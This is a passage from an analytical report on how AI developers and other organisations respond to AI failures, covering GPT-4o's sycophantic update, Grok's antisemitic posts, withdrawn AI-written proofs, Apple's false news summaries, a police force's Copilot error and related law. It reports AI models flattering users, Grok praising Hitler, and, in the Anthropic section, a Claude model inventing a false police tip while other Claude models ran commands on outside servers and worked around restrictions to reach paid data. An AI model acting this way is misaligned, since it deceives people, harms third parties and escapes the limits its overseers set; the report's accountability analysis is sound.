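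OpenAI also explained in the post why it had released the update. Its automated tests had gone well, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, but some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to release the update despite these reports, and wrote that "unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

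This is the most informative admission in the four statements because it describes a decision, the evidence available at the time and the alternative OpenAI rejected, so readers can judge whether the decision was reasonable. The decision wasn't obviously reckless, since a vague impression is weak evidence against two sets of good results, but those results came from tests that could not have detected the problem.

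OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated poorly. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little detail about the changes. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had become more flattering had no easy way to learn that an update was the cause.

OpenAI promised six improvements in its second post. It would treat bad behaviour, including dishonesty and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch. It would give more weight to testers' judgement, improve its automated tests and user trials, test more thoroughly whether models followed its published principles, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes, but they can't easily check the first because only OpenAI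 knows which launches its testers objected to and what happened next.

Neither of OpenAI's posts contained the word "sorry" or "apologise". The company acknowledged the wrong and accepted responsibility for it, but expressed little regret beyond "unfortunately". It also gave no advice to people who had already acted on the bad answers. Someone who had asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to leave a job, and received warm encouragement, would have had to find the posts on OpenAI's website to learn from them that the encouragement was suspect.

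### xAI on Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. According to Maginative, xAI changed the software around Grok at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. It also insulted Turkey's president. eWeek reported that Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation and a court ordered restrictions on access to Grok's posts. xAI deleted some of the posts and temporarily took the chatbot offline.

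xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July, more than three days after the faulty change had ended. It posted the statement on Grok's own account, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* noted, but the "we" in it was the company. In that respect it differs from the "apology" that Grok itself generated in January 2026. "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced," xAI wrote. Of the three chatbot statements, this has the strongest language about the offence.

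In a statement quoted by The Blaze, xAI blamed the failure on a change to a "code path upstream" of the Grok chatbot, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model". It said old code had made Grok "susceptible" to other users' posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said it had since removed that code and reworked the system, and that it would publish Grok's new instructions.

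The update changed what Grok was told to do, although "code path" suggests a bug in some distant part of the software. A chatbot like Grok receives a **system prompt**, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model reads before each user's message. The faulty code added old instructions to that prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. Another told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

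The update explains why Grok began to behave so much worse on the night of 7 July. If nobody changed the language model that day, the model alone cannot account for the timing. The update also explains why Grok repeated extremist views in conversations where other users had already expressed them.

The update does not explain why the model responded to its new instructions by praising Hitler. A chatbot told to be blunt could write rude film reviews, and it could match the tone of an angry post without adopting the post's politics. xAI was right that the change happened outside the model, but the output depends on the model as well as the instructions. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving several models the same instructions and posts. The instructions would be mostly to blame if all the models praised Hitler, and Grok's model would be mostly to blame if only Grok did.

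Musk himself blamed the foundation model, the large general model that a company trains first and then adapts into a product. On 12 July, within a day of the apology, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing caricature and "mechahitler". He said he had spent hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Musk may have been describing a long-running difficulty rather than the events of 8 July. If so, the two explanations are compatible, and the update set off behaviour that the model made possible. But a reader of the official statement alone would have concluded that the model was sound, which was convenient for a company that had launched a new model, Grok 4, that same week.

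The statement leaves out even more about the people involved. Someone at xAI wrote the instruction about offending people, and someone must have thought it was a good idea. Someone retired it but left it in the code, and someone approved the update, with or without testing its effect on Grok's replies. The company had also decided to let Grok post publicly without human review, and its staff took much of a day to stop the posts. Three days before the update, Musk had announced that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. xAI did not say whether that work was connected to the faulty change.

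xAI may have had good answers to some of these questions. An engineer could easily have reactivated a few old lines by accident, and a company need not publish that engineer's name. But OpenAI explained how it had decided to release GPT-4o without identifying any employee. xAI could have said whether it tested the update and why it kept the old instructions.

The difference affects how people judge the company. A bug is evidence of carelessness, which is a competence violation. An instruction to offend people is a choice, so readers who knew about it might have seen an integrity violation, which is much harder to repair. The words "code path" make the episode sound like a bug. Most people who saw only the opening lines would have missed the distinction, but the wording doesn't prove that xAI intended to mislead anyone, especially since it also disclosed the instructions.

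Publishing the new system prompt lets outsiders read what xAI intends Grok to do. But the July failure happened because code added instructions that xAI did not intend, and a published prompt would not necessarily include such additions. To check that this could not happen again, outsiders would need to see the complete text that reaches the model or test Grok after each update.

### OpenAI on three faulty proofs

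On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 unsolved problems, that one of its unreleased models had written. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error (a minus in place of a plus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

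OpenAI handled the errors much as a good journal would. It announced the withdrawal of three papers in a public change log and placed a notice on each explaining the gap in the proof. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and clarifying the assumptions behind others. It made all these changes, which affected about 2% of the collection, within a day or so.

When OpenAI announced its collection of mathematics papers in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it said that the collection came with procedures for revising papers. It also warned that some of the results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). After OpenAI withdrew papers from the collection, a spokesperson said that the company welcomed scrutiny, tried to correct errors quickly and withdrew papers that it could not repair, according to the Chinese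 financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The spokesperson called this process iterative, like other research.

Some outside experts agreed that the errors were unremarkable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) called repairs of this kind normal in advanced mathematics. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and that he expected people to find more. If he is right, further withdrawals would be a sign that the procedure is working.

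Other mathematicians objected to the release as a whole. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group's position that companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models. Correcting a sign error does not answer these objections, and a company that fixes every mistake its critics find still leaves them the work of finding mistakes.

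OpenAI did not promise any specific change in response to the error. It had already said it would add more computer-checked proofs as it obtained them. This is probably the most useful reform available, because a proof checker rejects an argument that depends on a wrong sign. Anyone can check the public collection to see whether OpenAI adds these proofs.

### How the four statements compare

The table checks the four responses against the five newspaper standards and also shows whether each company accepted responsibility, offered a remedy to the people affected, and promised reform. Switching off a faulty system counts as a repair, not a remedy, because it does nothing for people who have already seen the error.

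| Test | Tay (2016) | GPT-4o (2025) | Grok (2025) | Manuscripts (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, two days after launch | Yes, four days after the update, with details a week after it | Partly, over three days after the fault ended | Yes, the next day |
| Prominent | Partly, on a company blog | Partly, on the company's website | Yes, on the account that made the posts | Yes, on the papers themselves |
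| Specific | Partly, on the cause but not the tweets | Partly, on the cause but not the answers | Partly, on the cause but not the individual posts | Yes, on the gap in the proofs |
| Attached | No | No | No, and xAI deleted some posts | Yes |
| Kept on record | Yes | Yes | Partly, in a social media feed | Yes, in a public log |
| Responsibility | Partly, for lack of foresight | Yes, for the decision to launch | Partly, with an apology but no account of decisions | Partly, by withdrawing its own work |
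| Remedy | None announced | None announced | None announced | Notices and repaired papers |
| Reform | A condition for relaunch, broken by accident | Six changes to testing and communication | Code removed and instructions published | More computer-checked proofs, promised earlier |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Three days might be prompt for a company that had to investigate first, and a blog post in 2016 may have reached more people through press coverage than a tweet would have. But the largest differences in the table do not depend on close judgements. OpenAI attached its correction to the faulty manuscripts, whereas none of the companies attached one to a faulty chatbot answer.

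OpenAI was responsible for both the manuscripts and GPT-4o, so its general attitude to error is unlikely to explain the contrast. Like newspaper articles but unlike ChatGPT's private answers, the manuscripts had a fixed text and a public page for a notice. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof invalid, whereas many of ChatGPT's answers were bad without being false. The manuscripts were also cheaper to correct, because OpenAI owed nothing to people who had downloaded a free proof.

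Grok's posts are harder to explain this way, because they were public and each had its own web address. xAI could have replaced the worst of them with a notice, or replied to say that they were false. There are good reasons to remove hateful material, but someone who had read the claim about Jewish surnames before xAI deleted the post would not have found a correction in its place.

### Explaining a cause and helping the people affected

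The four cases fit the suspicion that developers explain causes more readily than they contact or compensate people. All four statements named a cause, two in considerable technical detail. None announced compensation or mentioned contacting the individuals affected.

The cases differ in whether anyone needed such help, so this is less damning than it looks. Mathematicians who read a withdrawn paper needed a notice on the paper, and they got one. Tay and Grok mostly offended people through public posts, and no company could list everyone who saw them or calculate what those people had lost. But some of Grok's targets were public figures, and xAI could have apologised to them by name.

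The sycophantic version of GPT-4o gave people personal advice, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes answers that endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI could have reached many of these people through ChatGPT. It may not have known which conversations had done harm, and reading them all to find out would have raised serious privacy problems. But it knew the dates, so it could have shown a short notice to everyone who had used ChatGPT in that period: "From 24 to 29 April, ChatGPT may have agreed with you too readily. If you are relying on advice it gave you then, please ask again or talk to someone you trust." OpenAI's two posts describe its response at length but do not mention such a notice.

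There are several plausible reasons for the imbalance. Engineers have to find the cause of a fault to repair it, so publishing the cause takes little more work. Naming a technical cause also reassures customers and investors, because it suggests that the problem is limited and that the company knows its extent. A message to each affected user may alarm people who had noticed nothing, and it could give some of them evidence for a legal claim. None of the three companies has said that it reasoned this way.

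The evidence for the pattern is thin. Only one of the four cases tests it well, and companies sometimes compensate people privately, though this would not have helped most ChatGPT users in April 2025, who did not know they had anything to complain about. The statements also came after public failures that the companies could hardly ignore. A developer may behave differently when it finds a problem before the public does, and Anthropic found some of the incidents it disclosed in October 2026 this way.

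## Cases where the correction was late, missing or misdirected

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each responded to their failures within about four days, and in their own names. Other responses were worse. Anthropic took more than eleven weeks to warn a police force about a false tip. Apple left the BBC to correct false headlines that carried the BBC's name. West Midlands Police denied using AI before admitting it. Microsoft, in another case, blamed a human for a tasteless travel guide. The Dutch government apologised years before it finished paying compensation.

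### A late warning to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a website where they ask the public for information about such cases. The tip's supposed author recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The model had invented all of this. The website did not even describe the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

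Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details or sending anything destructive (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*), but had not barred it from submitting forms. Sending a tip is an obvious example task on a page with a tip form, so much of the fault lies with the decision to run this test on live websites with such loose instructions.

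Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, which suggests that it was barely monitoring a test that could affect the outside world. It then took nine days to tell the police, who needed only a short message telling them to ignore the tip. Anthropic could probably have sent that message on the day it discovered the tip, although a company with several incidents to investigate may well need more than nine days to write a public report.

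The delay did no known harm. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, though the police have not explained why. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. That is correct for the tip, but partly because of luck, since a detective who received it could have spent eleven weeks looking for a witness who did not exist. The police made a similar point in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reminding technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

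Anthropic deserves credit for what it disclosed. The police knew nothing about the tip until the company told them, so it could almost certainly have kept the error secret. It named the model, quoted the tip and admitted the gap in its instructions. It also described arguably more embarrassing incidents, in which Claude models ran commands on other organisations' servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. It told each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

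The company did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding names is reasonable where a server has a security flaw, and the police still identified themselves.

Anthropic's explanation of the cause fits the Philadelphia case less well. It attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop, and said it was changing Claude's training to make misbehaviour less likely. But nothing had blocked the model on the police website, and it had broken none of the rules that Anthropic listed. Better training might have taught it not to lie to the police, but clearer instructions or a copy of the website that wasn't connected to the police would have been a more certain remedy.

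### Apple's summaries under the BBC's name

In December 2024 Apple launched a feature in Britain that used AI to condense several phone notifications into one. Within days, some iPhone owners received a summary that began "BBC News, Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was under arrest for the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of a US health insurer, had not shot himself. Apple's software had written the sentence, but at a glance it looked like a BBC headline.

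The BBC reported at the time that it had complained and that Apple had declined to comment. In November the feature had also wrongly summarised a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested".

More false alerts followed on 3 January 2025. One announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before he played in the final. Another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the Nadal alert seems to have come from a story about a different player, João Lucas Reis da Silva.

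Apple first responded formally on 6 January, more than three weeks after the BBC's complaint. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* quotes Apple's defence that the feature was optional and still in beta testing. Apple promised an update that would make clearer when its software had written a summary, and encouraged users to report anything unexpected.

Neither part of this defence covers the people who were harmed. An iPhone owner could switch the summaries off, but Nadal and Mangione had no such choice. False news sent to ordinary customers' phones has the same effect whether the product is finished or still being tested. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, objected that a clearer label "just transfers the responsibility to users". The label would have protected the BBC's reputation a little, since readers would have known whose mistake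 it might be. But it would not have told them whether Mangione had actually shot himself.

Apple suspended its AI summaries for all news and entertainment apps on 16 January (the date Willison records), after another bad summary of a newspaper's headline. This was about five weeks after the BBC first complained, and the BBC said it was pleased. Its article *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes an Apple spokesperson as saying, "We are working on improvements".

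In the statements that the BBC quoted, Apple did not apologise, say which alerts had been false or mention telling the people who had received them. The BBC had to correct the Mangione alert itself. Its first article on the alert said "He has not", but this reached only the people who read the article. Politico's Live Summaries also went uncorrected, but Politico had at least published them under its own name.

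Apple would have found it hard to contact only the people who had seen a false alert. Willison understood that each iPhone wrote its own summaries, without sending them to Apple. The BBC said most summaries were probably unique, because each depended on which notifications had arrived on that phone. Apple may therefore have had no record of who had read what. But it could have sent a notice listing the false headlines it knew about to every phone with the feature switched on. The BBC was in a worse position, because it knew only what its own app had sent, which was accurate.

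The feature returned later in 2025 with iOS 26, a new version of the iPhone's software. Users now had to choose whether to switch on summaries for news apps, and saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." (Miller, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). Apple said little about what else it had changed, according to 9to5Mac. The warning is honest, but following it means checking every headline in a feature meant to save people from reading every headline. It also cannot replace a correction, because it applies equally to true and false summaries.

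### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. The city council's Safety Advisory Group had excluded them three weeks earlier on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a report to the group, the police had cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

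MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked how this had happened. Chief Constable Craig Guildford and Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara blamed a Google search. Guildford also told the committee that his force had not used AI to prepare its intelligence reports, and Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he denied it repeatedly.

In January 2026 Guildford, the West Midlands police chief, wrote to the committee to withdraw this evidence. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and he offered his "profound apology", according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*. He said he had honestly believed his earlier answer and had not meant to mislead anyone. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) appeared on 14 January, the day the home secretary was due to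 address Parliament about the affair. In the Commons debate, according to Westminster Brief, MPs heard that one of Guildford's officers had blamed "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a falsehood invented by an AI system.

Knowing whether the false match came from a search engine or a chatbot helps people find other errors. If a researcher copied a mistake from a webpage, colleagues can find the page and see what else came from it, but if a chatbot invented a match, they need to check every other claim it supplied.

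In February the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) revealed confidential evidence that a Copilot query had also produced some of the force's key claims about violence in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played in November 2024. These claims mattered far more than the West Ham match, because the force's assessment of Amsterdam had been the "tipping point" in its decision to recommend a ban. Senior officers had repeated the inaccurate information to the Safety Advisory Group and to the committee.

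The false denial therefore delayed a wider check. It also added to other denials. In December the Dutch police had already contradicted the force's account of Amsterdam, including its claim that Maccabi fans had thrown local people into the river. Guildford stood by the officer who had spoken to the Dutch police and suggested that Dutch politicians had pressed their police to change the story. The handwritten notes of that conversation no longer existed, so nobody could use them to settle the matter.

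The police might well have recommended the ban without Copilot's error, so it would be wrong to conclude that Copilot caused it. The committee accepted that the match carried a real risk, and the police had reliable intelligence that some local people were talking of arming themselves before it. His Majesty's Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who reviewed the case for the government, found that the force had shown "confirmation bias", a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The committee agreed, and added that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". Officers who already considered the Maccabi fans unusually dangerous had little reason to doubt a false match that supported their view.

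Guildford apologised ten weeks after the match, too late for any correction to let the supporters attend. Many Jewish people in Birmingham told the committee they felt badly let down, and the acting chief constable, Scott Green, has since met members of the community to apologise. Guildford had left by 16 January, when the IOPC (2026), the police misconduct watchdog, said his retirement would not end its interest in him.

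Neither Guildford's letter nor the later inquiries establish that he lied. A chief constable with thousands of staff has to rely on what they tell him, and he may have repeated a colleague's mistake in good faith. But even an innocent false denial makes a competence violation look like an integrity violation. He could have avoided this by telling the MPs that he did not yet know where the match had come from.

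### The Ottawa Food Bank and the moral crumple zone

In August 2023 a travel guide on a Microsoft website ranked the Ottawa Food Bank, a charity that helps people who cannot afford to eat, third among the city's attractions. The guide advised tourists to "consider going into it on an empty stomach".

Microsoft removed the guide after people began mocking it online. In a statement to the technology site The Verge, the company blamed "human error". It said that a combination of "algorithmic techniques" and human review had produced the guide, not a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and that no unsupervised AI had published it. The food bank's spokesperson thought it was clear that no human editor had seen the line about the empty stomach.

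Microsoft's explanation leaves out the software that put a food bank on a list of attractions. If a reviewer approved the guide, then a human did make an error, so the explanation may be literally true. But that error was failing to catch a mistake the software had already made.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls the position of such a reviewer a **moral crumple zone**. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a person in this position to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

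One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little experience of flying by hand at that height, and they stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but they had so little practice because the autopilot normally did the flying. Most of the public criticism still fell on them.

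Blaming the person nearest an error is fair only if they had a realistic chance of preventing it. An editor with an hour to read one short guide to Ottawa should have noticed the food bank, but an editor who had to approve hundreds of guides in that hour would have had almost no chance, and the fault would lie with whoever set the workload. Microsoft did not say how its reviewers worked, but The Guardian and other newspapers reported in 2020 that it had ended the contracts of dozens of journalists and given software more of the work of choosing news for its websites.

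The Ottawa case is a mild example, because Microsoft did not name anyone or announce any punishment. The person at Ars Technica who lost his job over invented quotations fared much worse, although the site's own rules turned out to need changing. West Midlands Police could provide another example. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating a member of staff who had allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. That person could easily become a crumple zone, but the IOPC is also investigating Guildford and three serving officers, including the one who led the compiling of the briefing. It says these investigations will not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

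Companies also evade responsibility by doing the opposite and blaming the machine, as Air Canada did when its chatbot misinformed a customer. Smith's advice to trace a failure back to the people who made the choices counters both evasions, but only if the right people are identified. In the Ottawa case, they probably included whoever clicked "approve" and whoever decided how much software to use and how many editors to keep.

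### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For more than a decade, until 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. As a result, families went into debt and some lost their homes.

From 2013 a risk-scoring model helped the Dutch tax authority choose whom to investigate. It rated applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, based on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that a foreign nationality could raise the score. An official then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but did not learn why they had scored so highly. In 2020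 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

The penalties came from how officials read the law, not from the model. Under their reading, a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of a nursery's fees, lost the whole year's allowance. In their defence, the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019, and politicians had demanded a hard line after an earlier benefits fraud. Officials also pursued some parents because of the childcare agency they used, without using the model. The model made foreign parents more likely to be investigated, but people's later decisions caused the worst of the damage, and repairing or removing the model would not have cancelled any debts.

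The Dutch government admitted fault far more fully than most companies have for errors involving an algorithm. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published a report called *Unprecedented Injustice*, and within days the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent. In January 2021 the prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologised and resigned with his cabinet.

Paying the money has proved much harder. Almost 70,000 people had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, far more than the government first expected. By 2025 officials had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims, which usually entitled them to the standard payment of €30,000. Parents who had lost more than that, such as a house or a business, had to apply again for the rest. Thousands of them were still waiting for a decision in 2025, and the process was unfinished at the start of 2026, five years after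 the cabinet resigned.

The delay has reasonable explanations. Officials can pay the standard sum once they establish that the authority wronged a parent, but to compensate that parent fully, they have to work out what the parent's life would have been like without the debt, often from incomplete records that are ten or fifteen years old. The government could have sped this up by offering larger fixed sums, but it would then have overpaid some families and underpaid others. Even so, parents in debt may have been better off with an approximate payment in 2021 than an exact one in 2027.

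The government was right to apologise before it had paid everyone. Parents it had called fraudsters needed to hear quickly and publicly that they were not. But it promised redress at the same time, before it knew how many people it owed or how it would assess their losses. A parent still waiting in 2026 has reason to doubt the apology as well as the promise, because Smith's definition of an apology includes a commitment to redress.

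### Errors that leave no case

Each of these failures became public because someone noticed it and could make others pay attention. The shop's customer with the headphones has none of the advantages that helped in these cases. Anthropic searched its own records, the BBC has millions of readers, and MPs can summon a chief constable. The food bank's listing was absurd enough to spread as a joke, and Dutch journalists, lawyers and politicians pursued the benefits scandal for years.

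Case reports cannot show how often AI errors go uncorrected. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 1,000 false answers in a year, customers notice 50 of them, and the company corrects 40 of those. The true correction rate is 4%, but a researcher who collects the known cases will calculate 80%, because the collection omits the 950 errors that nobody noticed.

The known cases can also make organisations look worse than they are. Journalists have little reason to write about a company that discovers a small error, emails the few people affected and refunds them. They are more likely to write about a late or dishonest response, or a conspicuous silence such as xAI's in January 2026. Nobody knows how far these two distortions offset each other.

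Maier avoided this problem by starting from published stories instead of complaints. A researcher could do the same with a chatbot by taking a random sample of its past answers, checking the facts in each, and finding out how many people who received a false answer ever got a correction. But Maier could buy the newspapers he studied, whereas only the organisation that runs the chatbot has its answers. Even Anthropic, which could search its own records, described only the cases it had "identified to date".

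## When the law requires a correction, a notice or a remedy

Four areas of law can require an organisation to pay for an error made by its AI system, correct it or report it to the authorities, but no general law requires it to correct every false statement the system produces. The four areas differ in who learns of the error, and none reliably ensures that other people who received the same false answer are told.

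| Area of law | When it applies | Possible result | Who learns of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent statements | Someone relies on a careless false statement and loses by it | Compensation | The person who lost money, and the public if journalists report the case |
| Defamation | A false statement damages someone's reputation | Damages, a ban on repeating the statement, or a published correction | The person defamed, and the public if there is a correction or a court case |
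| Data protection | An organisation holds or produces inaccurate information about an identifiable person | Correction, deletion or a fine | The person described and a regulator |
| Incident reporting | An AI system causes or threatens very serious harm | A report to the government | A public authority |

### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount within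 a week.

In February 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot, and an employee admitted privately that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada planned to make this fix without announcing it, and still refused to refund the difference. It later said it had offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt had not accepted.

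Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

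This was the tribunal's reading of Air Canada's argument, and the airline may not have meant to go that far. But the argument as Air Canada worded it was hardly stronger, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. The same objection applies to Apple's advice to verify its news summaries. A prominent warning on the chatbot might still have helped the airline, because it would have made Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot seem less reasonable.

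In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and the cost at bereavement rates. By the tribunal's own figures they should have been C$670.88, because it made two C$10 addition errors that both reduced the award.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is weaker legal authority than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), writing to other lawyers in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The decision also helped only one customer. The tribunal did not order Air Canada to look for other people who had received the same answer, nor had Moffatt asked it to. Anyone else the chatbot had misled would have had to learn of the error from news coverage, which existed only because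 Moffatt had spent over a year pursuing a few hundred dollars.

### Defamation and the duty to retract

Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation. A statement legally counts as published once one person other than its subject receives it, so even a chatbot's private answer can defame someone.

Many US states have **retraction statutes**, which limit the damages a publisher can owe if it promptly corrects a false statement. In Washington state, a publisher that receives a correction request has 30 days to issue a correction or ask for evidence that the statement was false. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains that after an adequate correction, the person defamed cannot recover damages for loss of reputation. Washington's statute follows a model law that the American Bar Association approved in the 1990s. *Model defamation reform slow to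 catch on* (Tannenbaum, 2003) reported that few states had adopted the model law a decade later.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Georgia law requires a person to request a correction or retraction before claiming punitive damages for defamation. This gives the injured person a reason to complain early. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist worked out within 90 minutes that this was false. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because it had warned users about errors and partly because Walters admitted he had suffered no loss (Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes all the grounds). Walters could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI to correct or retract the answer.

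Legislators wrote these correction statutes for the press. The Arizona Legislature's *Publication or broadcast of correction prior to demand* covers corrections in newspapers and magazines and on radio and television, so it might not benefit an AI company. Washington's test is more flexible. It requires a correction to appear with a prominence and in a medium likely to reach the same audience as the falsehood.

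It is unclear what this would mean for a chatbot. As with the shop's false returns policy, if the company had kept the conversations, a message to each user who received the falsehood would fit the test better than a notice on a website. Walters's case did not settle this because he never asked for a correction.

Some laws outside the United States come closer to what a chatbot's users need. Britain's *Defamation Act 1952* let a publisher make an "offer of amends", including practicable steps to notify people who had received copies of the statement. Scotland's current version, *Offer to make amends* (2021), combines a correction, a "sufficient apology", reasonable publication of both, and compensation. In Ireland, a court can order a correction. The correction previously had to reach "all or substantially all" of those who received the defamatory statement, but the Irish Statute Book's *Amendment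 of section 30(2) of Principal Act* replaced that wording in 2026 with a requirement of the same or similar prominence.

The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a more limited duty for AI companies, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A company seldom knows in advance that its chatbot will defame a particular person, but it does know of the falsehood once that person shows that a quotation or conviction is invented. Volokh thinks the company should then take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from repeating it. The company could check each answer against a list of known falsehoods before showing it to the user. Volokh accepts that this filter would block some harmless answers and miss some reworded falsehoods.

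Volokh argues that blocking a false answer should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. But blocking an answer doesn't tell anyone it was false, and a company that followed only his proposal would have little reason to contact people who already believe the falsehood.

### Robby Starbuck's claims against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a US activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, discovered in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was making false claims about him, including that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 (Fortune, 2025). He sued Meta in April 2025 and alleged that the claims had continued long after the company said it had dealt with them.

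Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, responded publicly soon after Starbuck announced the lawsuit. He called the situation "unacceptable", apologised for it and for the failure of Meta's earlier fix, and promised to find the cause of the problem. Fox Business reported Starbuck's reaction under the title *Robby Starbuck says it's too late for Meta to apologize*.

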